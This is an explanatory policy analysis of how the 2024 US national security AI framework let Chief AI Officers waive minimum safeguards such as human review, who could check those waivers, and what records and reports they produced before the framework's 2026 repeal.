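An agency uses an AI tool to watch its classified network for insider threats, meaning employees who might steal or leak secrets. When the tool flags someone, an analyst reviews the flag and decides whether to suspend that person's account. The agency's own guidance requires this review to meet the human-oversight duty. Without that guidance, the agency might not need a waiver to skip the review, because the duty did not clearly require anyone to review each output. Departments did write such guidance, and DoD (2024) reported that it was developing department-wide guidance on how to implement the minimum practices and certify compliance.

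In April 2025, the tool's managers ask the Chief AI Officer to waive the review so that the tool can suspend accounts by itself. It produces 400 flags a week, and an analyst takes two days to get to each one. A thief could copy thousands of files in that time.

The Chief AI Officer consults the agency's privacy and civil liberties officer, who points out that most flags are false alarms. She suggests a compromise in which the tool suspends the account at once and an analyst reviews the flag within a day. This would stop most thefts and keep a human involved. The Chief AI Officer could accept the compromise but decides that the agency can't spare the analysts.

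On 1 May 2025, the officer signs a written determination that reviewing each flag is an unacceptable impediment to protecting classified information, based on a risk assessment of this tool on this network. The officer could also have argued that the reviews increase privacy risks, because analysts read employees' messages. Grave damage would have been harder to show, because the officer would have had to find that the two-day wait would cause it, not just that it might.

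The waiver takes effect that day. The officer has to tell the agency's leadership immediately. The framework gave the officer three calendar days to tell the department head and the National Security Adviser, so that deadline is Sunday 4 May. None of these people has to approve the waiver.

Later that month, the tool suspends the account of an employee who has been working late to meet a deadline. Nobody has to tell her about the waiver. But the officer waived only the human-oversight duty, and the framework had extra safeguards for AI that affects federal personnel. The agency should therefore tell her that it used AI in a decision about her access to classified information and, where practicable, let her appeal to a human. She could appeal only after the suspension, whereas the analyst would have reviewed the case before it.

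In November, the agency extends the tool to its overseas offices, where people log in at hours that the tool flags as suspicious. This is a significant change of context, so the Chief AI Officer has to reassess the waiver, but may still keep it.

The waiver reaches its one-year limit on 1 May 2026 and expires unless the officer renews it. If it expires, the analysts have to start reviewing flags again. A full-year renewal should run until 1 May 2027.

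Five weeks later, on 5 June 2026, Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance". NSPM-11 does not mention existing waivers. A renewed waiver would probably have become pointless that day, because the duty it waived no longer existed. The officer's obligations to review and reassess it would have ended too. If the waiver had expired instead, the analysts would have been back at work for five weeks when the human oversight requirement ended.

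The agency's own guidance might still have required the reviews. Trump told agencies to update their policies after the new government-wide guidance came out, which suggests their existing policies could continue until then. But "associated guidance" might include policies that agencies wrote to carry out NSM-25. If so, the agency's requirement to review each flag also ended on 5 June.

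## The officials who answered for a waiver

In the invented example, the Chief AI Officer ended the reviews with one signature. The *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* also required that officer to help the agency use more AI. Other officials received reports about waivers, sat on boards and handled complaints, but the framework gave none of them explicit power to block a waiver.

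### The Chief AI Officer's job

A department could keep the Chief AI Officer it had appointed under the civilian rules, even if that person had little experience with intelligence or military systems. The officer needed enough expertise and authority to do the work, but the framework set no minimum rank and did not require the officer to work full-time on AI or report directly to the agency head.

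The framework listed 18 duties for the officer, several of them about control. The officer kept the yearly inventory of high-impact AI, which had to include uses under a waiver. The officer also oversaw compliance with NSM-25 and the framework, assessed the risks of particular systems where necessary, and set up controls so that the agency used only AI that complied with the rules.

Other duties of the Chief AI Officer were about expanding the use of AI. The officer had to look for good uses of AI, recommend where to invest, "identify and remove barriers, as appropriate" to its responsible use, and advocate for its benefits inside the agency and in public.

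The officer was the agency head's senior adviser on AI and took part in the leadership's main decision-making meetings. The officer also chaired the AI Governance Board, a committee of senior officials, or chose its chair.

### The ban on delegation

Chief AI Officers could not delegate the authority to grant waivers. Their staff, including deputies, could draft a waiver but not grant it. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide for technical experts considering government work, identifies one such deputy at the Department of Energy, where the director of the Office of Strategy and Technology Roadmaps is also the deputy Chief AI Officer.

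The framework did not explain the ban on delegation. The ban probably helped to keep waivers rare, since every request had to go to one busy person, and it made clear who was responsible for each one. But it applied only to granting waivers. An officer could apparently have let a deputy revoke them or do the annual review, although renewing a waiver is close enough to granting one that the ban should have covered it.

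The ban also didn't limit how many Chief AI Officers a department could have. A footnote let the Secretary of Defense combine the waiver reports of the Pentagon's components into one. This suggests the drafters expected some components to have their own Chief AI Officers who granted waivers.

If the Chief AI Officer post was vacant, nobody could grant a new waiver, so the safeguards would have stayed in place. But existing waivers would have continued until they expired, with nobody clearly responsible for reassessing them. An acting officer could probably have granted waivers, because acting officials normally have the powers of the office, but the framework did not address this.

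### Promoting AI and policing it

The officer's two roles conflicted most directly over waivers, because a safeguard that protects people can also be a barrier to using AI. In the insider-threat example, the analysts' review was both, so one duty gave the officer a reason to keep it and another gave a reason to remove it. The officer had to decide whether the review was an "unacceptable impediment" to operations.

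An officer in this position has an incentive to favor the waiver. A new AI tool is a visible achievement, whereas nobody may ever notice the mistakes that a human reviewer prevents. The people those mistakes would harm, such as a traveler on a watchlist, have no say in the officer's career.

The same Chief AI Officer could also have evaluated a system, chaired the board that received the evaluation, and waived human oversight of the system. The framework named the officer as a possible reviewer for a system's independent evaluation. The agency then had to make the evaluation available to the Governance Board, which the officer might chair.

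The Pentagon's recent appointments show how strongly an agency can emphasize adoption. Cameron Stanley, a former Amazon Web Services executive, has been its Chief Digital and AI Officer since January 2026. Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* is the official account of his appointment. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley Starts as DOW's Chief Digital and AI Officer* reported that his team would define "AI deployment velocity metrics" for the department's leading projects. Neither article shows that Stanley granted a bad waiver, or any waiver at all. But an official whose team measures how fast the department deploys AI is poorly placed to judge whether a safeguard slows deployment too much.

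There is still a good case for letting this officer decide. Whether a waiver is safe depends on technical facts, such as how often a model is wrong and whether a reviewer would catch its errors. The officer kept the inventory and could assess the system, so was likely to know these facts. A privacy lawyer might understand the possible harm better but know less about the tool.

An official whose only job was to prevent harm might refuse too many waivers, because they would get the blame for accidents but not for delays. Agencies would then have more reason to avoid the waiver process by finding that their AI was not high-impact. An officer who wants AI to succeed also has a reason to be careful, since a scandal could set back adoption for years.

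Some officials have held both roles. Vinh Nguyen was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer and also led AI adoption across agencies, according to his biography in Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Council on Foreign Relations). Nguyen thinks the choice between deploying AI quickly with few guardrails and no longer using it is a false one.

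These reasons support involving the officer in every waiver, but they support less strongly letting the officer decide alone. The 2024 framework could have required a second approval, as the General Services Administration does, and assigned it to an official with no responsibility for adoption. Because a waiver could last a year, a delay of a few days for this approval would usually have been tolerable.

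### Who could overrule the officer

The Chief AI Officer was the only official the framework explicitly allowed to revoke a waiver. The table lists the other officials' roles.

| Official or body | Role | Stated power over a waiver |
|---|---|---|
| Agency head | Appointed oversight officials and received the officer's reports | None |
| National Security Adviser | Received waiver reports and the inventory | None |
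| AI Governance Board | Governed the agency's use of AI, including barriers and risks | None |
| Privacy and civil liberties officer | Gave advice if the Chief AI Officer asked for it, and reported on waivers | None |
| Other oversight officials | Oversaw issues such as safety and transparency | None |
| System operators | Used the AI and could report problems | None |

The agency head could almost certainly have stopped a waiver, because the Chief AI Officer worked for the head. The head could have told the officer to revoke it, or adopted a rule requiring the head's approval for every waiver.

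It is less clear what the head could have done if the officer refused to grant a waiver. The framework gave that power only to Chief AI Officers, so the head probably could not have signed the waiver instead. But the head could have pressured the officer or appointed a more willing one, since the officer had no special protection against removal.

The National Security Adviser was in a weaker position because most Chief AI Officers worked for other departments. The adviser could have raised a bad waiver with the department head or the President. The National Security Council's Deputies Committee could also have amended the framework, but that would have been a slow way to deal with one waiver.

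The State Department's Chief AI Officer had to report any waiver to both the Secretary of State and the National Security Adviser. When Horizon published its guide in June 2026, Marco Rubio was Secretary of State and acting National Security Adviser. Both reports would therefore have gone to him, and the White House would have had no separate adviser to question the waiver.

The AI Governance Board brought together officials responsible for technology, cybersecurity, data, privacy, purchasing, budgets, law and the agency's main mission. The Chief AI Officer, or someone the officer had picked, ran its meetings. The board had to meet as often as necessary to check that AI was performing as intended. The framework set no voting rules and did not require the officer to bring waivers to the board, though a board could reasonably have discussed them as part of managing risk. An agency could use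 an existing committee as its board, so some agencies may not have created a new one.

The privacy and civil liberties officer was a member of the board and could advise against a waiver. The framework left this official's existing legal powers unchanged, so if the Chief AI Officer ignored the advice, the privacy officer could still take the matter to the agency head.

Agency heads also had to designate officials to oversee their agencies' AI activities. These officials had more independence than the board because they reported directly to the agency head or the head's principal deputy. The head had to make sure they had enough information, training and money. At a minimum, every agency needed officials responsible for privacy, civil liberties, transparency and safety.

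But agencies only had to *consider* giving them most of the tasks on the framework's list, such as reviewing misuse and setting up a channel for anonymous complaints. It is also unclear whether a bad waiver would have counted as misuse. If an officer had waived human review, an operator who skipped the review was following the agency's decision, so an oversight official might have had no incident to report until the AI harmed someone.

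Operators were the most likely to notice that a waiver was causing problems. They could report unsafe uses, but the framework did not give them the right to switch off the AI or refuse to use it. The Chief AI Officer could also waive the minimum practice that required reporting channels. If that happened, the framework's separate whistleblower provision would still have applied. It was meant to let staff report concerns about privacy, civil liberties and safety to oversight officials.

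### Personal accountability under Pillar IV

The accountability policies under the framework's fourth pillar had to require proper records and provide for investigating and correcting misuse. Agencies also had to train the officials who decided whether to deploy AI.

The policies had to hold people accountable for their "contributions to and use of AI system decisions and action". The framework named developers, operators and users as examples, but not officials who granted waivers. An agency could have added those officials, since the list was not exhaustive and waiving a safeguard contributes to what happens next. It could also have followed the wording closely and left them out.

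This could have produced an unfair result. Suppose the insider-threat tool wrongly flags an employee, and a security guard takes away her badge because of the flag. The agency's policy has to cover the guard because he is a user of the AI, but it might not cover the officer who ended the analysts' reviews, even though a review could have prevented the mistake.

The framework set no penalty for a bad waiver, so an officer whose waiver led to serious harm would not automatically have faced discipline, an investigation or the loss of the waiver power. It also did not define what made a waiver improper, beyond a failure to follow the procedure. If the officer had consulted a colleague, obtained a risk assessment and written down one of the permitted grounds, a violation would have been hard to prove, even if the decision was unwise.

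The agency head could still have disciplined or replaced the officer under ordinary employment rules, and inspectors general and courts had their own powers. Within the framework itself, the officer was accountable mainly because superiors would know who had granted the waiver and why. That could deter a careless officer only if the superiors cared about the safeguard. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, made a similar point about the policy that replaced the framework, writing in his part of Nguyen and Horowitz that human accountability "only works if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks and balances".

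### Section 6702 and the intelligence agencies

The framework added to the duties that Chief AI Officers already had under earlier laws and orders. For example, section 6702(b) of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2023, which Congress passed in December 2022, required the head of each intelligence agency to choose a senior official to oversee and coordinate work on AI.

The section applied only to the intelligence community and did not mention waivers or human oversight. The official's duties included bringing together the purchasing, technology, staffing and finance needed "for the adoption of artificial intelligence solutions".

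Summaries of section 6702 emphasize different parts of it. In their *Fact Sheet on FY23 Intelligence Authorization Act*, Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee highlighted "effective and ethical use" and the official who would oversee AI. AGORA's *FY2023 NDAA, Section 6702*, an entry in an online collection of AI laws, describes the aim as boosting adoption. Both are accurate, because Congress told the Director of National Intelligence to write policies that would speed up adoption and also follow the intelligence community's ethics principles. But apart from regular meetings with the Director, the only specific task Congress gave the agencies' AI officials was about adoption.

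The framework's citation was also out of date. In December 2023, Congress inserted a new subsection (b) about the Director's policies for testing, documenting and buying AI. It moved the provision on agency officials to subsection (c), according to the amendment notes in the US Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. The White House issued the framework ten months later and still cited subsection (b). The drafters almost certainly meant the original provision, because the new one gave Chief AI Officers no duties.

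In December 2025, Congress renamed the officials Chief Artificial Intelligence Officers and told them to adopt policies for sharing AI code and models with other intelligence agencies, as AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025) records. The same law requires the head of each agency to track how its AI performs, including whether it is safe, fair and lawful. The provision on the officers has since moved again, to subsection (e), in the version of the code on congress.wiki.

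As a result, the repeal of the framework affected the officer's two roles differently. Congress still requires intelligence agencies to have Chief AI Officers to coordinate adoption. The duty to enforce the minimum practices came from the White House, so President Trump could end it without Congress. In NSPM-11, he made commanders, directors and agency heads accountable and did not mention Chief AI Officers.

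### Who held the posts in the intelligence community

Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, already had a Chief AI Officer, John Beieler, when the framework came out. Beieler confirmed his appointment in April 2024, according to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI's John Beieler Assumes Chief AI Officer Role*. He also served as Haines's science and technology adviser. Federal News Network reported that he led a council of Chief AI Officers from the 18 intelligence organizations.

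By July 2026, it was unclear whether anyone still held Beieler's post, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). The House Intelligence Committee had just approved a bill that would establish the post in law. The officer would advise the Director on AI and lead the community's strategies for adopting the technology.

Congress had already assigned work to the intelligence community's Chief AI Officer without creating the post. The December 2025 law requires the community's Chief Information Officer to coordinate with the Chief AI Officer on finding AI systems that agencies can share. Under the text on congress.wiki, the Chief AI Officer must also set standards for testing AI models, but the Director can give that task to someone else. If the post is vacant, someone else can therefore set the testing standards, but the Chief Information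 Officer has no Chief AI Officer to coordinate with on sharing.

The Director's office was also shrinking. Bill Pulte became acting Director in June 2026, after the repeal, and soon began firing staff. He had promised to cut hundreds of jobs, according to *Trump's acting director of national intelligence begins firings at agency, sources say* (Faulders and Schulze, 2026). The office still had a chief of civil liberties, privacy and transparency, Rebecca Richards, whom ODNI listed among its leaders under Pulte.

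### Other departments

Paras Malik was the Treasury's Chief AI Officer in mid-2026 and also a counselor to Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Horizon, he led the AI Transformation Office, which the department set up in 2025 to coordinate both the adoption and the governance of AI. He therefore had the same dual role as other Chief AI Officers, but he also had direct access to the head of his department. That access could have helped him resist a program manager's pressure for a waiver, but it would have helped less if the pressure came from the Secretary.

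The framework also required State, Justice, Homeland Security and Energy to have Chief AI Officers. Section 6702 did not require these departments to have one outside their intelligence offices.

### The Pentagon's changing AI office

The Biden administration ordered the creation of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office in late 2021. The office merged several earlier organizations, including the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and Project Maven, a military AI program. Its chief reported directly to the deputy defense secretary.

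That changed in August 2025, four months after the minimum practices took effect, when Deputy Secretary Stephen Feinberg moved the office under the department's research and engineering branch. DefenseScoop's *Cameron Stanley emerges as frontrunner to be next Pentagon CDAO* described the move as effectively a demotion. Feinberg said it would speed up the delivery of AI while preserving the office's legal responsibilities. But the department's AI chief now worked for a branch that develops new technology, which probably made it harder to defend a safeguard that slowed a project.

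Three people led the office during the 13 months when the minimum practices were mandatory. Douglas Matty served from April to December 2025, and Andrew Mapes then became acting chief. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced Cameron Stanley's appointment on 12 January 2026, as MeriTalk's *Pentagon Names Cameron Stanley Next AI Chief* reported. Many senior leaders and technical staff also left the office during 2025. If Matty had granted a one-year waiver in his first month, Stanley would have had to decide whether to renew it. He might have had to rely on the written determination alone, because the people who had assessed the risks could have left.

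In February 2026, the Pentagon made Stanley its senior official for applied AI, one of six officials leading its technology priorities, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Taps Cameron Stanley to Lead Applied AI* (2026). He remained Chief Digital and AI Officer. Three weeks before the repeal, he told a House subcommittee in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that he wanted to explain how his office was "equipping" the department's most demanding users.

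The Pentagon renamed the CDAO as the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026 (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). In September, Trump had ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their documents and job titles. The order did not change existing law, so the statutory title in the intelligence agencies is still Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer.

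The renamed office discloses less about who is responsible for its work. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's website used to list other officials but now names only Stanley and his principal deputy, Mapes. An anonymous source told Vincent that several other senior posts were vacant and that Colonel Molly Solsbury no longer ran the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI software for command and control. Pentagon spokespeople would not say who now runs it.

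## Records and reports a waiver had to produce

Every waiver was supposed to appear in seven records. The Chief AI Officer kept two, three went to the officer's superiors or the White House, and the public could see at least part of the other two. The *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* created six of these records. Congress already required the seventh, the privacy and civil liberties officer's annual report, under section 803 of a 2007 law.

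| Record | Who read it | Classification | What the reader could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written determination | The Chief AI Officer, and anyone the agency showed it to | No rule | Check the reasons against the permitted grounds |
| Central record of waivers | The Chief AI Officer | No rule | Keep track of reviews and expiry dates |
| Immediate report | Agency leadership | No rule | Tell the officer to revoke the waiver |
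| Report within three days | Department head and National Security Adviser | No rule | The head could order a revocation, and the adviser could object |
| Annual inventory of high-impact AI | National Security Adviser | No rule | Compare agencies and ask questions |
| Section 803 report | Agency head, Congress, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board and the public | Unclassified as far as possible, with a classified annex if necessary | Congress could hold hearings, and the Board could make recommendations |
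| Annual count | The public | Unclassified | See how many waivers there were |

The government's ordinary classification rules applied where the framework had no rule of its own. A determination about a secret surveillance tool would almost certainly have contained classified information.

### Records inside the agency

The written determination was probably the fullest record, because it contained the Chief AI Officer's finding and was based on the risk assessment. The framework did not specify who could read it or how long the agency had to keep it. But a privacy and civil liberties officer could probably have insisted on seeing it, because the U.S. Code requires agency heads to give these officers access to the material the officers consider necessary for their work.

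The same law requires agency heads to make sure decision makers consult these officers. An agency head who regularly let the Chief AI Officer leave out the privacy office would therefore have had trouble complying with that law, even if the waiver clause allowed it.

Chief AI Officers also had to "centrally track" their waivers. The framework set no format, so a spreadsheet would have been enough. Tracking mattered most for the annual review, because the officer needed a complete list of waivers to review. It could also have revealed patterns, such as six offices in one agency each asking to skip testing for the same model, which would probably have meant that the agency's testing process had a problem. But each officer tracked only one agency's waivers, and the framework created no register for the whole government.

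The officer had to report a waiver to agency leaders immediately and to the department head within three days. In a large department, these were different people. The National Security Agency is part of the Defense Department, so its leaders would have heard first and the Secretary of Defense up to three days later. The officer had to give the waiver's scope, justification and supporting evidence, which should have been enough for a superior to question a weak case.

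### Reports to the White House

The National Security Adviser received the three-day report as well, and the annual inventory. The adviser was the only person meant to learn about waivers from every department, so the adviser's staff could have noticed that one department had waived a safeguard that another was following for a similar tool, and asked why. The framework did not require the adviser to answer the reports or pass them on.

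A footnote let the Secretary of Defense combine the Pentagon's waiver reports and the Director of National Intelligence combine those of the intelligence agencies. This would have given the adviser fewer and more consistent documents to read.

But combined reports are hard to reconcile with the three-day deadline. If the Navy granted a waiver on a Monday and the Air Force granted one that Friday, the Secretary could not have covered both in one report without reporting the Navy's waiver late. The footnote did not extend the deadline, so read strictly, it allowed the Secretary to combine only waivers granted within the same few days. A busy department could easily have read it as permission to send a summary every few months.

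Combining the reports also put the Secretary's or Director's staff between the officer who granted the waiver and the White House. The staff could have sent a poorly argued report back for more work, or cut so much evidence that the adviser had too little to judge the waiver. The footnote also did not specify which of the two combined reports would cover agencies that belong to both the Pentagon and the intelligence community, such as the National Security Agency.

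The inventory listed all of an agency's high-impact AI uses, including those under a waiver. It described each use's purpose, benefits and risks, and how the agency was managing the risks. An adviser who knew that an agency had ten waivers could see from this list whether it had 12 high-impact uses or 500. The framework did not explicitly require the inventory to name the safeguard the officer had waived, but an agency could hardly have explained how it was managing the risks without mentioning that safeguard.

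### Section 803 reports and Congress

Neither NSM-25 nor the framework created a separate report to Congress on waivers. When the memorandum came out, Ashley Deeks, a former National Security Council lawyer, told Just Security that it required several reports to the National Security Adviser or the President but none to Congress. She said Congress should try to find out how agencies were carrying out the memorandum.

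The framework did provide an indirect route. Privacy and civil liberties officers had to include all waivers in their Section 803 reports, with the scope, justification and supporting evidence. By law, those reports go to the "appropriate committees of Congress", and the U.S. Code names six:

- the Judiciary Committees of both chambers
- the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs
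- the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform
- the intelligence committees of both chambers.

The Armed Services Committees, which oversee the Pentagon, are not on the list. An officer may send them the report anyway, because the list is not exhaustive. But an officer could have reported a waiver for an Army tool only to the named committees, leaving out the members who know most about the Army.

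Waivers at the Energy and Commerce Departments might not have appeared in any Section 803 report. NSM-25 covered both departments, but the statute does not require either to have a privacy and civil liberties officer who files these reports unless the Oversight Board adds it to the statute's list. Every covered agency did have to produce a yearly report on its AI oversight, but the framework did not require that report to list waivers, and only the agency head had to receive it.

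Congress has also made the reports less frequent. The 2007 law required them quarterly, but Congress changed this to twice a year in 2014 and once a year in December 2022. A committee could therefore have learned of a waiver many months after it took effect.

The officers had to describe waivers consistently with "appropriate protection of sources and methods", meaning the ways agencies collect intelligence. That was a good reason to keep details out of the public version but a weaker one to keep them from Congress, since the law allows a classified annex and two of the six committees oversee intelligence. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center worried that agencies would read the phrase too broadly. She told Just Security that such reporting had often produced "sanitized reports with little detail", perhaps because agency leaders vetted them, and that she would wait to see how much agencies disclosed.

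Regardless of the framework, a statute requires Section 803 reports to describe the type of advice a privacy officer gave and the response to it. If the officer had advised against a waiver and the Chief AI Officer had granted it anyway, that disagreement arguably belonged in the report.

### What a count would have shown

The Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence had to publish an unclassified report each year giving the total number of waivers and the number still active. Other department heads had to do so "as appropriate", which may have let some of them skip the report.

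A count would have shown the public whether agencies were using the waiver power and, over several years, whether waivers were becoming more common. But it did not have to list the safeguards that the officers had waived, the systems involved or the reasons.

The number of waivers could even have been a misleading measure of risk. Suppose one agency has a single waiver, which removes all twelve safeguards from a model that puts people on a watchlist. Another has ten waivers, each of which excuses a translation tool from one check on its training data. The first agency's one waiver is far more dangerous than the second agency's ten. Civilian agencies had to publish a summary of each waiver, which would have made the difference obvious.

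The framework also didn't explain how to count waivers. A waiver renewed four times could count as one or five. "Total" could mean all waivers an agency had ever granted or only those from the past year. The Director of National Intelligence could arguably have published one number for all 18 intelligence organizations. Outsiders then couldn't have told whether the waivers came from the CIA or from a small office in another department. The National Security Agency's waivers could have appeared in the Pentagon's count, the Director's count or both.

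A reader would also have needed to know each agency's number of high-impact uses, which was in the unpublished inventory. That number would not have included any AI that the agency had decided was not high-impact.

### What agencies have published

Neither the Pentagon nor the Director of National Intelligence seems to have published a waiver count, and no other covered agency's count is easy to find. Agencies may still have granted waivers. Even an agency that granted none had to publish a count of zero.

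The framework set no date for the first count. It was due by October 2025 if the year ran from October 2024, when the White House issued the framework, or by April 2026 if the year ran from the start of the minimum practices. Both dates were before the repeal. But an agency that counted by calendar year could have planned to publish its 2025 figures later in 2026, after the repeal had ended the duty.

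The Section 803 reports provide more information. The most useful is the CIA's *803 Report* (2026), which covers 2025 and so includes the first eight months of the minimum practices. The agency's privacy office wrote that it had made AI governance a priority, advised on the CIA's AI governance policy, and consulted on efforts to align with the 2024 framework. This is good evidence that the CIA still treated the framework as active policy in Trump's first year back in office.

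The CIA's report does not mention waivers, and it has no classified annex. The simplest explanation is that the privacy officer followed the framework and the agency granted no waivers in 2025, or at least none that the officer knew about. But the officer may have left waivers out to protect sources and methods, or reported them in a separate document.

The CIA's report also doesn't give the total number of reviews the office carried out. The law requires information on that number, but the report only explains how the office counts reviews. It does show that the office received 14 complaints from inside the agency and three from the public, and that the office found all three public complaints lacked a sufficient factual basis. A reader can't tell whether any of the 17 complaints involved AI. Patel's prediction that the reports would be sanitized seems to have been about right.

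The Director of National Intelligence's office publishes more detail but takes longer. ODNI's *Office of Civil Liberties, Privacy, and Transparency Annual Report* (2025) covers 2024 but came out in November 2025. The office counted 40 reviews, assessments and pieces of advice that year. It also advised a new council of the intelligence community's Chief AI Officers, using ethics documents that predate the framework. The report's account of this AI work does not mention waivers, which is unsurprising because the minimum practices became mandatory only in April 2025. An edition for 2025 would be much more informative, but none seems to be public yet.

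These delays would have limited what Congress could do. In the insider-threat example, the Chief AI Officer signed a one-year waiver on 1 May 2025. If the agency had published its report as quickly as the CIA, on 8 April 2026, the committees would have had about three weeks before the waiver expired. At ODNI's pace, the committees would have read about the waiver in November 2026, six months after it expired and five months after Trump repealed the framework.

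The repeal probably also ended the duty to list waivers in Section 803 reports. In 2027, officers would normally have reported any waivers that agencies granted in early 2026. Without that duty, the public may never learn of them.

### The Oversight Board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is an independent executive branch agency that reviews counterterrorism programs. The U.S. Code (2017) requires it to review Section 803 reports and allows it to make recommendations to the officers who write them. It had members from both parties and access to classified information, so it was the outside reader best placed to notice a bad waiver. Patel told Just Security in October 2024 that the board was already examining national security AI.

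Three months later the Board lost most of its members. Trump fired two Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, and the chair was already due to leave. That left one Republican, Beth Williams. LeBlanc told Hendrix in *Watching the Watchers* that the Board needs at least three members to conduct business. The Record reported that without them the Board could not open or close projects, although its staff could continue work it had already approved.

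LeBlanc and Felten sued, and a district judge ruled in their favor on 21 May 2025. The D.C. Circuit put that ruling on hold on 1 July in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). The judges later paused the appeal because the Supreme Court had agreed to hear *Trump v. Slaughter*, according to a case history also titled *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025). The case was probably still undecided on 13 November 2026, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) called on the court to side with the fired members.

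PCLOB's *Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), issued that September, confirmed that the Board had no quorum. In April 2026, Williams was still its only member, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The Board therefore lacked a quorum for most of the time that the minimum practices were mandatory, though it may have had one for a few weeks in mid-2025 between the two court rulings.

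A spokesperson told Nextgov that the Board was still producing staff reports, under rules that the full Board had adopted in October 2024 for periods without a quorum. One of these reports supported a major surveillance power. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, objected that the only remaining member was a former Trump appointee. The CIA's privacy office also answered requests from the Board in 2025, and both examples in its report are about surveillance.

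If a Section 803 report had disclosed a troubling AI waiver, the Board's staff could have read the disclosure. If the Board had approved an AI project before January 2025, the staff might have been able to look into the waiver as part of that project. But the Board could not have opened a new investigation, and it probably could not have made a formal recommendation.

### The departmental offices

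The offices that write the Section 803 reports have also changed since January 2025. An Assistant to the Secretary of Defense used to run the Pentagon's privacy, civil liberties and transparency office. The Department of War now calls that office "former" and has moved its responsibilities to the Director of Administration and Management.

The statute requires a privacy and civil liberties officer to report directly to the head of the department. The Pentagon could still comply, for instance if the director personally holds that role. But an official who also has a large administrative job may have less time to question an AI waiver, and the office's title no longer mentions the Secretary.

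The offices at the Department of Homeland Security were weak even before 2025. Patel told Just Security that they had consistently failed to stop abuses such as religious profiling and intelligence reports on journalists, and she blamed their limited powers and a lack of support from the department's leaders. In March 2025, a month before the minimum practices took effect, the department announced layoffs of nearly all the staff of its Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties. The department uses AI in border screening and immigration.

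The intelligence agencies seem to have kept more of their capacity. The CIA's privacy officer, Mark Mouser, has a team and a dedicated lawyer, though he is also the agency's transparency officer and its liaison to the Oversight Board. In 2024, Rebecca Richards's office, under the Director of National Intelligence, had staff in three of the Director's centers, including the National Counterterrorism Center, where they could advise officials who were still planning an activity. It is unclear how many of those posts survived the firings that began there in June 2026.

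## How waivers have worked in civilian agencies

No national security agency seems to have published a waiver count under the 2024 framework, so the best evidence of how Chief AI Officers use waivers comes from civilian agencies. Officers there have had almost the same waiver power since March 2024, first under M-24-10 and then under M-25-21, and their agencies must publish a summary of each waiver. They have hardly used this power, and agencies have far more often asked for extra time, decided that their AI was not high-impact, or left their public records incomplete.

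### The three waiver clauses

Both sets of civilian rules, OMB's M-24-10 and Vought's M-25-21, gave the waiver power to the Chief AI Officer alone and required a written determination about a specific system. The 2024 *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* did the same. The table compares the other terms of the three documents.

| | M-24-10 | M-25-21 | 2024 framework |
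|---|---|---|---|
| Risk ground | The practice would increase risks to safety or rights "overall" | Same | The practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety |
| Operations ground | Unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations | Same | Same |
| Security ground | None | None | Exceptionally grave damage to national security |
| Reporting | To OMB within 30 days | To OMB within 30 days | To agency leadership immediately, and to the department head and National Security Adviser within three days |
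| Publication | Summary of each waiver and its justification | Same | Yearly count |
| Time limit | No expiry, but yearly certification | Same | One year, renewable |
| Extra time to comply | Up to a year, if OMB agreed | None | None |

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also requires civilian agencies to publish how many of the AI uses they keep out of their public inventories have a waiver, and how many practices are waived for each. Readers can therefore tell a system that skips one safeguard from one that skips all of them, which they could not have done from the framework's count. The Pentagon must follow these instructions for its AI outside national security systems, but the intelligence agencies do not have to.

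### Extensions in 2024

Under M-24-10, agencies had until 1 December 2024 to follow the minimum practices or stop using the AI. An agency that couldn't meet the deadline could ask OMB to extend it by up to a year for a particular use. It had to explain why it was late, how it was limiting the risks in the meantime and how it would eventually comply. OMB could refuse an extension, but a waiver didn't need its approval, so on paper a waiver was the easier option.

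Agencies chose extensions anyway. By 16 December 2024, they had identified 227 uses of AI that affected people's rights or safety, and OMB had granted extensions for 206 uses in that category, according to the CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*. The exact share is uncertain because agencies kept adding to their lists. By 23 January 2025, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* included 351 such uses, but the 206 with extensions were still more than half of that larger total.

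The inventory also marked which uses had waivers, but the CIO Council, which brings together the agencies' chief information officers, gave no total for them in its summary. In a statement from the same period, DoD (2024) reported that it had no waivers under the civilian rules and would not issue any "at present".

The wording of the waiver test probably explains why agencies preferred extensions. An agency that hadn't finished evaluating its AI could rarely claim honestly that finishing would increase overall risks or obstruct critical operations. Agencies most often wanted to postpone independent evaluations, the mitigation of emerging risks, and impact assessments, which take time and staff but seldom endanger anyone.

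When Vought replaced M-24-10 in April 2025, he gave agencies another year to document the practices without their having to ask. Safeguards originally due in December 2024 were now due on 3 April 2026, 16 months later.

That year, agencies published plans for complying with M-25-21. FedScoop found about 20 of them for *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump*. All but three discussed waiver procedures, but no agency said it had approved a waiver. Four agencies, including Labor and Veterans Affairs, said none of their uses needed one.

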